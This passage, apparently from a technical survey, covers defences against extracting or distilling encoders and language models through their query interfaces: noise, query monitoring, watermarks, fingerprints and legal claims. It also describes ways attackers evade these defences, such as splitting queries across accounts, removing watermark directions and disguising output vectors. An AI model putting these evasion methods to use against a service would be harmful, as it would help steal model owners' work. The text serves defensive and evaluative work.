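Many of these methods began as defences for classifiers. Dziedzic and colleagues examined five of them and found that each relied on something encoders lack.

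Prediction poisoning should degrade a copied model without harming the head a customer trains. To do this well, the model owner needs to know the customer's task and labels, but in feature-only adaptation the labels stay with the customer, and every customer has different ones.

Query detection looks for inputs that differ from normal ones. This is harder for a general encoder, which should accept almost anything, than for a traffic sign classifier, which should receive pictures of traffic signs. PRADA, a well-known detector, also misses attackers who send natural images, which are good enough to copy an encoder.

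Proof of work makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer, and customers whose queries look suspicious get harder puzzles. The difficulty depends on how much each answer reveals. The existing method calculates this from a classifier's probabilities, so it can't be applied directly to an encoder, which doesn't return any. An owner could still give every customer the same easy puzzle to slow down floods of queries.

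Watermarking and dataset inference only help to recognise a copy after the theft, and their usual forms depend on labels or on the boundaries between categories.

Dziedzic and colleagues found one way to detect some attacks. These attacks query the service with two altered versions of the same image, and the owner can spot the pair by comparing new results with those the customer has already received. This method would not catch StolenEncoder, which sends each image once.

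### Penalising wide coverage

A customer with one task sends similar inputs, and their features fall in a small part of the feature space. Copying the whole encoder takes much more varied inputs. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence based on this difference, which adds more noise as a customer's features spread out.

B4B measures the spread with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put nearby vectors in the same "bucket". A simple way to do this is to draw 12 random directions and note, for each, whether a vector points along it or against it. Twelve yes-or-no answers give 2¹², or 4,096, buckets, the number used in the experiments. The service keeps track of c, the share of buckets that a customer's features have reached, and adds random noise with standard deviation

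σ = λ (exp(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1).

The owner sets α, the amount of noise a customer should receive after reaching a share β of the buckets. Dubiński and colleagues set α to 1, β to 0.8 and λ to one millionth, which keeps the noise tiny at first. The noise is about 0.0002 when a customer has reached 30% of the buckets, 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. In their tests, classifiers did no better than guessing once the noise reached about 0.5.

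Fifty thousand images from an ordinary task filled less than 30% of the buckets, while about 100,000 varied ImageNet photographs filled 80%. The noise therefore hardly affected honest customers, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 90.4% to 90.2%. Copies suffered badly:

| Attacker's queries | Copy's CIFAR-10 accuracy without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 ImageNet photographs | 65.2% | 35.7% |
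| 100,000 ImageNet photographs | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| 100,000 images from the web | 64.9% | 41.0% |

This is a much better tradeoff than adding the same noise for everyone. In the same setting, both sides lost less than 1% with uniform noise of 0.1, and between 15% and more than 40% with uniform noise of 10.

The table may still overstate how well B4B protects a model, because the second attacker kept requesting answers that made the copy worse. The early answers contain almost no noise, so a sensible attacker would stop sooner or give the later answers less weight in training.

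An attacker can also open several accounts and use each for a different kind of image. B4B therefore transforms the feature space differently for each account, for example with an affine transformation, which multiplies every vector by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. A head trained on one account's features works as well as before, but vectors from two accounts no longer match. To combine them, the attacker has to send some of the same images through both accounts and learn to translate one version into the other.

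The tests used the first 10,000 images from each account for this purpose. Two accounts with 50,000 queries each produced a copy with 39.6% accuracy, and six accounts sharing 100,000 queries produced one with 26.6%. The two-account attacker did much better than the single account that sent 100,000 queries, but still far worse than without B4B.

An attacker may need fewer than ten thousand shared images. An affine transformation, like the heads in the algebraic attacks, is a set of linear equations, so about 2,049 suitable images would determine it for 2,048 features without noise. Adding accounts could then take fewer queries than the tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues also tried converting the features to lists of zeros and ones, which are harder to translate, but this lowered honest customers' accuracy to 88.8%.

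B4B can mistake an honest customer for an attacker, or an attacker for an honest customer. A picture library that wants to make its whole archive searchable needs features for every kind of image and would soon receive noisy ones. A thief who wants to copy only the encoder's ability to read chest X-rays would stay within a few buckets. Dubiński and colleagues mention other penalties, such as higher prices or slower answers. These seem fairer to the library because it would notice them and could complain.

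### Watching the traffic

An owner can also look for suspicious queries instead of altering the model's answers. A single query gives little evidence of extraction, because ordinary photographs and search questions were enough to copy the encoders of Clarifai, OpenAI and Cohere.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore judge queries to language models in windows of 1,500. Their detector turns each query into a feature vector and compares the window with past traffic that the owner believes to be honest. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form it is

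D = S(window, window) + S(past, past) − 2 S(window, past),

where S is the average similarity between queries from the two groups. Suppose past queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other. If the queries in a new window have the same similarity to each other and to the past ones, D is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If an attacker's queries have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.3 to the past ones, D is 0.2.

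The detector's alarm threshold can be set without examples of attacks. The detector compares random batches of past queries with each other and uses the value that 95% of the results fall below.

The detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of honest windows and caught every window that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of windows in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, but only 59.0% when the share was a twentieth. Detection drops sharply because, under the formula, D shrinks with the square of the attacker's share. In the example, D falls from 0.2 to 0.002 at a tenth and to 0.0005 at a twentieth.

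An older method caught 70.5% of the windows in which a twentieth of the queries were part of an attack, but raised false alarms on 14.2% of honest windows. On a service with 15 million queries a day, divided into 10,000 windows of 1,500, that would be 1,420 false alarms a day, compared with 30 for the newer method. PRADA did no better than chance when Liu, Guo and Dong used it in its original form, flagging 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

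They also tested attackers who chose queries that resembled normal traffic. On film reviews, this reduced detection at a twentieth from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. Attackers may do better with methods the researchers did not try, such as rewording good queries to look ordinary.

The past traffic must be free of attack queries. When 5% of it came from an attacker, the detector raised alarms on 62.7% of benign windows. An owner who starts monitoring after an attack has begun might therefore train the detector to treat the attack as normal.

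Detecting extraction would be harder on a large service than in these tests. The honest queries in each test mostly came from one kind of task, such as reviewing films or sorting news, whereas customers of a general encoder send queries for many different tasks. An attacker who sends 50,000 queries on a day when the service handles 15 million also makes up only a third of one percent of the traffic, far below the shares in the tests. Testing each account separately avoids this dilution but leaves fewer queries to examine. The accounts that Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, less than half a window. The owner would have to group accounts, for example by payment details or network address, and test each group's traffic together.

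*MISLEADER* (2025) builds its defence from several models distilled from the original and does not assume that attackers' queries look unusual.

### A theoretical limit

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) considers defences that use only the distribution of a customer's queries. It proves that no efficient defence of this kind can both let every honest customer use the model freely and stop every extraction for all models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that no fast method can recover a secret string of bits from sums of some of its bits when some of the sums are wrong.

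The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which showed how someone can learn a function through queries while hiding their purpose from anyone watching. If a monitor with realistic computing power cannot tell these queries from honest ones, it must allow both or block both.

The theorem means that an owner should not expect a general guarantee from monitoring alone, but it does not rule out measures that change the answers. It also does not show that an attacker can copy a particular encoder with disguised queries. Decision trees are much simpler than encoders, and the queries might be too numerous or too strange for a service that accepts only photographs.

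### Shared randomness and planted knowledge

A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each token, so a service that returns text can control those numbers, an option that a feature service lacks. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a service that sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each group. The group and the count determine the random numbers used for the answer.

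Suppose 50 accounts each ask the same 200 questions about algebra, in the same order. An ordinary service would give 10,000 different answers. This one gives every account the same answer to each question, so the attacker pays for 10,000 answers and gets only 200 different ones. A customer with one account notices no change, because the answers have exactly the same probabilities as before and are independent of each other.

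The theory for this simplest case bounds the difference between a student's performance on its training data and on new data. With K accounts and T answers per account, the bound normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With shared randomness, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, as if the attacker had a single account.

Diao and colleagues trained small models on answers from Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights:

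| Test and student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on answers with shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

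The defence removed between 19% and 44% of what the students would have gained. The experiment favoured the defence because the attacker asked every question in ten wordings, so up to ten answers could share the same random numbers. An attacker with 10,000 different problems would lose less, and so would one who sent all similar questions through the same account. The defence can also affect honest groups, such as researchers who test a model from many accounts and would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers separate access.

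Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to waste the attacker's queries instead. Some attackers automatically choose their next question from unfamiliar terms in the last answer. The defence gives suspected attackers answers with an added sentence that mentions a real but useless topic, such as humoral pathology, the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. When the attacker asks about it, the answer mentions more such topics. Each subject has 1,500 of these topics, and each topic leads to three others.

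GPT-4.1 was the target, and each attacker had 500 queries. Across five tests in medicine, finance and law, the defence reduced the copies' average agreement with GPT-4.1 from 44.0% to 37.8%. On one set of medical questions, agreement fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. Filtering out irrelevant answers did not help the attackers, because the filter also removed useful ones.

Attackers could evade the defence more simply by splitting their queries among sessions, because the service flags users based on the length and wording of their questions and the number in each session. When an attacker divided the 500 queries among 20 sessions, the defence lowered agreement on the medical questions by 1.1 points instead of 8.2. The defence also had almost no effect on attackers who prepared all their questions in advance, as a company might if it wanted solutions to a long list of programming tasks.

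### Degrading answers for suspected copiers

An owner who suspects a customer of extraction can keep answering but make the answers worse. *BESA* notes that many detection systems do this instead of refusing. A refusal would reveal that the owner had noticed, and the attacker could move to another account. An attacker who does not notice the worse answers keeps paying for bad training data.

But a flagged customer may be innocent. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 accounts belong to people copying the model. A detector that catches 94% of them and wrongly flags 0.3% of the others would flag 94 copiers and about 300 honest customers, so about three-quarters of the people receiving worse answers would be innocent. A wrongly flagged hospital might train a head on noisy features and blame its own scans for the poor results.

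The rate of false suspicions depends heavily on the threshold. Dai and Dong's method flagged none of 8,242 honest questions at their chosen threshold, but 1.3% at a slightly lower one and 4.2% at a lower one still. These questions came from standard test sets, and a real customer's long session might look more suspicious. An irrelevant sentence about ancient medicine is a mild penalty compared with a wrong answer.

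Secretly altered answers are hard to justify for medical or other safety-critical uses. An owner can start with a measure the customer can see and challenge, such as a lower query limit or an identity check. This gives attackers some warning, but they then need time and perhaps a real identity for each new account.

### Testing the defence before release

Published tests use other encoders and other data, and the attackers in them often did not know about the defence. An owner should therefore try to copy the model through the defended interface before opening it to customers. The test attacker should have everything a serious outsider might have, including a good public model, plenty of unlabelled data, several accounts and a full description of the defence, except for its secret keys and random numbers.

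The results need five measurements:

- the copy's accuracy, on tasks hard enough to separate good encoders from mediocre ones;
- its agreement with the original, which for an encoder means fitting the same kind of head to both and comparing the predictions;
- the number of queries and what they would cost;
- the accuracy of a control, which starts from the same public model and uses the same data but none of the service's answers;
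- the loss of accuracy for honest customers, including those with unusually varied data.

Suppose the owner of an X-ray encoder charges $2 per thousand images and wants to know whether a new defence is worth using.

| Invented test | Honest customer's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy's agreement with the original | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 80% | 86% | $100 |
| Defence, attacker unaware of it | 83% | 62% | 65% | $100 |
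| Defence, attacker prepared for it | 83% | 76% | 81% | $180 |
| Control, no answers from the service | not applicable | 70% | 73% | $0 |

If the owner had tested only the unaware attacker, the defence would have looked perfect, because that attacker's copy did worse than the control. Against the prepared attacker, the defence only reduced the copy's gain from the service's answers from ten points (80 minus 70) to six, and added $80 to the attacker's costs. It also led honest customers to misread ten more X-rays in every thousand.

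The defence is probably not worthwhile for this owner, because eighty dollars would not deter a competitor and the extra errors would harm patients. The result might be different at another strength, so it makes sense to repeat the test at several strengths and plot the copy's accuracy against the honest customer's. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) calls this plot an adversary-benignity curve. A useful defence has at least one strength that reduces the copy's accuracy much more than the customer's.

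If an attack succeeds in this test, the defence is inadequate, and this is much easier to fix before customers have built products on the interface. The model may still be unsafe if the attack fails, since a better attacker could succeed. The owner should repeat the test whenever the encoder, the returned features or the account limits change.

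## Proving that a model was copied, and the legal remedies

An owner whose defences have failed may later find a rival selling suspiciously similar features. Seeing the rival's weights would not show whether the model was copied, because a functional copy has its own weights. Usually the owner can only query the rival's model as a customer and study its outputs. The owner therefore has to prove copying through some trait that a copy acquires in training and an independent encoder lacks.

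### A secret shift in the features

EmbMarker, which Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Are You Copying My Model?*, plants such a trait in the features of a text encoder. A planted trait is called a watermark. The owner secretly picks 20 trigger words and a vector t of length 1. The words are moderately common, with frequencies between 0.5% and 1% in a large collection of Wikipedia text. Rarer words might never occur in the thief's texts, and very common ones would alter the features of too many honest customers' texts.

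If a text contains k different trigger words, the service calculates Q = min(k, 4)/4. Where e is the text's ordinary feature vector, it then returns

(1 − Q)·e + Q·t,

rescaled to length 1. Suppose there are only two features, with e = (1, 0) and t = (0, 1). One trigger word gives (0.75, 0.25), which rescales to about (0.95, 0.32), so the similarity to the secret vector rises from 0 to 0.32. With two trigger words it is 0.71, and with four the service returns the secret vector itself.

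A copy trained on these vectors also learns the shift. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it some texts made of four trigger words and others made of four ordinary words, and measures how similar each returned vector is to t. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of similarities. It finds the value at which the shares of the two sets lying below it differ most, and calculates the probability, called the p-value, of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Peng and colleagues suggest a p-value threshold of 0.005 for asserting that a model was copied.

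Tests of the method used features from an OpenAI encoder. When a copy was trained on marked features of news articles, its features for trigger texts were on average 0.129 closer to the secret vector than its features for ordinary texts. The difference was 0.007 for a copy trained on unmarked features. The p-value was below 0.00001 on all four text collections, and honest customers' accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. VLP-Marker extends the idea to models that handle several kinds of input, according to *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (2024).

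### Removal and repair

EmbMarker is weak because it moves every marked vector towards the same point. In *WARDEN*, Shetty, Teng and colleagues (2024) showed that a thief can compare the service's vectors with those of a public encoder, look for a direction that the unusual ones share, and remove it before training the copy. On news articles, this cut the difference in similarity from 0.128 to 0.003 and raised the p-value above 0.2. The copy's accuracy fell by less than a point on news articles and by 2.7 points on film reviews.

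Their repair, also called WARDEN, divides the trigger words into groups and gives each group its own secret vector. The owner accuses a suspect if any vector gives a low p-value, so a thief who misses even one can still be caught. But each extra vector also raises the chance of accusing an innocent model. With five independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, at least one will give a false alarm about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Shetty and colleagues found unreliable p-values for unmarked models when they used many vectors. They advise owners to also consider the size of the difference in similarity, and to choose the number of vectors in a preliminary study.

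WARDEN still depends on particular words. In *WET*, Shetty, Xu and Lau (2024) considered a thief who rewords each text several times and trains on the average of the resulting vectors. Few rewordings keep all the trigger words, so averaging dilutes the mark. For emails, the AUC of the owner's test fell from 97% to 69%, where 50% is guessing. On news articles several times as long, it stayed at 100%, probably because rewording a long text tends to add new trigger words.

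WET, the method proposed in the same paper, uses no trigger words. It multiplies every feature vector by a secret table T and rescales the result to length 1. In the experiments, each of the 1,536 new features was a mixture of 25 old ones. To test a suspect model, the owner multiplies its vectors by the pseudoinverse of T, which undoes the mixing, and compares the results with the original unmarked features. Averaging the vectors of several reworded texts doesn't remove the mark, because the result is still T times an average of the original vectors. The AUC was 100% in every test, with or without rewording. But the comparison vectors carried a mark made with a different secret table, so this result shows that the owner can recognise the right key and is weaker evidence about unrelated encoders.

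If an owner switches WET on, customers have to re-embed their stored documents and retrain their heads, as they would after a change of encoder, because marked vectors bear little resemblance to unmarked ones. They lose little performance after that, because a new head can adapt to the mixing.

### Marks tied to meaning

Several newer methods mark texts according to what they mean. *RegionMarker* (2025) defines secret regions in a simplified version of the feature space and marks every text that falls inside them. Rewording a text changes its meaning little, so the text usually stays in its region.

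*From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SemMark, which uses locality-sensitive hashing to divide the space into regions and marks half of them. B4B uses the same technique to measure how widely a customer's queries range. In SemMark, a small network calculates a separate mark for each text from its features, so texts with similar meanings get similar marks and there is no single direction to remove. The mark makes up at most 30% of the mixture, and unusual texts, whose vectors have few close neighbours, get the strongest marks.

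SemMark also makes the owner's test harder to notice, because it uses ordinary texts. Four trigger words in a row don't look like a normal query, and a thief who recognises such queries can answer them with meaningless vectors. This defeated EmbMarker and WARDEN on all four of Li and colleagues' text collections. SemMark's test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰, and honest customers' accuracy fell by at most half a point.

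GeoMark goes back to a single secret vector but adds it only to texts in separate regions of the feature space. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*. The owner takes the features of one real text as the secret vector w, then chooses five anchor points far from w and from one another. The 4% of texts nearest each anchor form its neighbourhood. If a text falls in any neighbourhood, the service adds 0.4·w to its features and rescales the result. The watermarking adds 0.017 milliseconds per query.

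Chen and colleagues compared GeoMark with WARDEN, WET and EspeW, which marks only some of the numbers in each vector. The table shows on how many of four text collections the owner could still prove copying with a p-value below 0.05.

| Method | No countermeasure | Shared direction removed | Texts reworded by GPT-4o mini | Features reordered | Features cut from 1,536 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
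| WARDEN | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| EspeW | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| WET | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GeoMark | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The loss of quality was small for all of them. GeoMark lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points and WET by at most 0.5.

These rankings are uncertain. When Li and colleagues removed shared directions, WARDEN's mark survived on all four collections and EspeW's mark failed on at least two, roughly the reverse of the result in the table. Both groups used the same OpenAI encoder as the original model and BERT for the copies, so the difference must come from details of the attack and the settings. Each group also found that its own method was the most robust.

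### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a trait the encoder already has, so the owner doesn't have to change the features and can test for copies of a model released years ago.

A model's output vectors are its obvious fingerprint. If a suspect model returns nearly the same vectors as the original for thousands of texts, it is probably a copy. But a thief can easily disguise the vectors by rotating them all, multiplying them by a constant, or adding the same vector to each. Rotation and translation leave the distances between the vectors unchanged, and scaling changes them all by the same factor. Customers who train their heads on the disguised vectors lose little accuracy. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining all three lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for face recognition and by 0.9 to 2.8 points for text.

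The same disguises defeat watermark tests that use a secret vector in the owner's coordinates. For example, if the thief reverses every vector, EmbMarker's trigger texts end up farther from the secret vector than ordinary texts do. GeoMark's test should survive rotation and scaling, because the owner has the suspect model embed the secret text and measures similarities to the resulting vector, but translating the vectors could still disrupt the test.

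Zhang and colleagues undo the disguise before comparing. Let pᵢ be the suspect's vector for input i and qᵢ the owner's. They look for the scale α, rotation R and shift d that make

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖αRpᵢ + d − qᵢ‖²

as small as possible. The owner's vectors have length 1, so they lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the radius of the sphere that best fits the suspect's vectors gives the scale. The rotation comes from the same singular value decomposition that Linear Feature Alignment uses to match images with category names. What remains of the sum is the distance between the two models. For one copied face encoder, this distance was 0.29 before the disguise, 329 after it and 0.29 again after alignment.

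The method needs many inputs. With 500 texts, none of the four text tests gave significant evidence of copying, but with 2,000, all four did. This is probably because a rotation in 1,536 dimensions can make a few hundred points fit almost anything.

The harder part is deciding how small a distance proves copying. Zhang and colleagues test whether the suspect's distance to the original differs from its average distance to three other models. They got p-values of 0.001 or less for all their copies, but they report no test on an innocent suspect, and their formula could easily flag one as a copy. Suppose the comparison distances average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an innocent model is 0.9 from the original. With three comparison models the test statistic is (1.0 − 0.9)/(0.1/√3), or 1.7, which is weak evidence. With a hundred it is 10, which looks like proof, although the innocent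 model is no closer to the original than before. An owner would do better to collect many innocent encoders and count how many come as close to the original as the suspect does. Each pair also needs its own alignment, since a suspect aligned only with the owner's vectors will look closest to those.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference uses the owner's training data as the fingerprint. An encoder often responds slightly differently to inputs it was trained on than to new ones, and a copy can show some of the same difference even though it was never trained on that data. Dziedzic and colleagues had found the classifier version of the method unsuitable for encoders, and they adapted it in another paper in 2022.

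The owner fits a statistical model to the suspect's features for some of the private training images. The owner then checks whether the suspect's features for other training images fit this model better than those for new images from the same source. If they do, the suspect may have learned from the owner's encoder. The new images must come from the same source because otherwise the test might detect a difference in camera or hospital instead of copying.

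This test works best when nobody else has the training data. An independent encoder trained on ImageNet would also treat ImageNet photographs differently from new ones, so the test can't show that a suspect encoder learned from another encoder trained on the same photographs.

### Tracing a stolen adapter

Many services combine a public model with a private adapter, such as one trained with LoRA. If somebody steals the adapter file and runs it behind their own service, the owner can use the public model to help detect the theft. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, send the same inputs to a service and to their own copy of the public model, then subtract one set of scores from the other to isolate the adapter's contribution. A classifier compares summaries of these differences for two services and estimates whether both use exactly the same adapter.

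The test was demanding because the non-matching adapters had the same task, public model and size, and differed only in that they came from separate training runs. The AUC was 0.94. At a threshold meant to catch 95% of true matches, 10% of the non-matching pairs also counted as matches. The result comes from only five held-out services, all using BERT for one language task.

A false-match rate of 10% is too high for searching the market. If one of 50 services uses the stolen adapter, an owner who checks them all can expect about five false matches and at most one true one, so most of the accusations would be wrong. The method is better suited to checking a service that the owner already suspects for other reasons. It also requires full scores and the exact public model. Yao and colleagues could not reliably detect the adapter when their copy of the public model differed from the one the service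 used.

### How an innocent model gets accused

Marks tied to meaning can produce false accusations because some regions are closer to the secret vector than others before anyone marks them. If the secret vector comes from a text about football, articles about other sports will already be closer to it than articles about banking. When Li and colleagues used their regions with one fixed secret vector, copies trained on unmarked features still gave p-values below 0.01 on all four collections. On film reviews and emails, texts in the regions that would carry the mark were farther from the secret vector than the others, so the owner has to check the direction of a difference as well as its size.

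Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with *RegionMarker*, which they rebuilt from its description because no official code was available. Their version flagged unmarked models as copies on three of the four collections, though the original may do better. GeoMark's p-values for unmarked models were all above 0.38.

The later tests of GeoMark and SemMark count any p-value below 0.05 as a detection, a threshold ten times the one Peng and colleagues suggest. This looser threshold might have wrongly flagged an unmarked model, because Peng and colleagues report only that the p-value was above 0.03 for two of their four unmarked copies.

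Shared ancestry is a particular problem for fingerprint tests. Two companies that start from BERT and train it on the same public search questions may end up with models that have similar features, even if neither has queried the other's model. Tamber and colleagues suspected that Cohere's commercial encoder had also started from BERT, so this could happen in practice. The comparison models therefore need the same public ancestor as the suspect and, as far as possible, the same training data. If they come from unrelated families, the test may detect only the common ancestor.

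Finding a genuine watermark in a company's model doesn't identify the thief. The company may have innocently fine-tuned an open model that someone else trained on stolen features, and the mark may have survived the fine-tuning. The watermark test's p-value measures how surprising the similarities would be if there were no mark, not the probability that the company is innocent. To identify who sent the queries, the original model's owner needs account records, payment details and logs.

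The accuser may also be dishonest. Someone who tries 1,000 secret vectors on an innocent model can expect about five to give a p-value below 0.005 by chance, and can then present one of those as a watermark. An owner can rule this out by depositing the secret key, or a cryptographic hash of it, with an independent party before offering the service, and by fixing the test and threshold at the same time. A court-appointed expert can then run the test once, on the suspect model and several innocent ones, without being told which is which.

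### Terms of use and trade secrets

Breach of contract is the most direct claim. If the terms forbid customers from training a competing encoder on the features, the owner has to prove that the defendant accepted the terms and broke them, and a watermark is good evidence of the breach. But a contract binds only its parties. A company that downloads a copy from somebody else usually hasn't agreed to the terms, and false names on the accounts make it harder to show who did. Even an owner who wins may struggle to collect damages from a company in another country.

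In the United States, copyright law can also override a contract claim. Genius, a song lyrics website, alternated straight and curly apostrophes in its transcriptions and found the same pattern in lyrics that Google displayed. A federal appeals court rejected its contract claim in 2022 because the claim amounted to enforcing a copyright that Genius did not own, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), however, another appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings that copyright did not protect. A feature service resembles both cases, so an owner who proves copying could still lose.

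A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Private weights fit this description well, so trade secret law is a natural basis for a claim against an employee who takes the file. Extraction through queries is harder to classify. US federal law treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as legitimate ways to learn a secret, but misrepresentation as improper. The European Union's 2016 directive likewise allows people to observe, study and test a product that is available to the public.

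An owner's trade-secret claim is stronger if the defendant used false identities or bypassed a technical barrier, for example to obtain reasoning that a language model's provider hides from customers. The scale of the collection may also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote on the website. Owners should keep records of how they restricted access, because a court will ask what steps they took to protect the secret.

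### The weak claim to copyright

Copyright does little to protect model outputs. Karim explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine* (2026) that copyright protects original works by human authors, and that most copyright offices have refused to treat AI outputs as such works. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author, and by March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to review the decision. If nobody owns the copyright in an answer, training on it does not infringe that copyright.

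Even a human author would have no exclusive right to the abilities a copy acquires. Copyright protects the expression in a work, but not its ideas, facts, systems or methods. Karim cites *Lotus v. Borland*, in which a US court refused to protect the menu structure of a spreadsheet program. A feature vector is even less likely to qualify for copyright than a written answer, because it is a list of numbers that a fixed calculation produces from the customer's own input.

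A model's answer may repeat a protected passage from a book, but any copyright claim would belong to the book's author or publisher. A customer may also add enough original writing to an answer to own copyright in the result. Neither case gives the model's owner a general claim against distillation.

### Whether learning from outputs should be lawful

Owners argue that copying lets a rival avoid most of the development cost. In the Clarifai attack, $16 of queries produced an encoder almost as useful as the original on some tasks. If contracts don't stop such copying, owners may return less informative features or stop offering them, which would hurt customers who only want to train a classifier.

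Karim questions whether learning from answers is theft at all, and compares it to a student who attends a professor's public lectures, takes notes and later builds a shorter course from them. The comparison has some force, particularly because many AI developers trained their own models on text and pictures without the creators' permission, and defend this as lawful. But it fits a customer who openly pays for answers much better than the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described, because a student at a public lecture hasn't given a false name or agreed not to teach.

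The law could penalise deception without banning all training on another model's outputs. A rule against using false identities and evading access limits would cover the worst conduct in the 2026 campaigns, while still allowing researchers to test a model and companies to train small models with the owner's permission. A general ban on training with another model's outputs would be much too broad. Features are outputs, so the ban, taken literally, would forbid a hospital to train a head on features it had bought. Terms of use can be too broad in the same way, so a feature service's contract should expressly allow customers to train heads for their own tasks and forbid them to train an encoder that reproduces the features.
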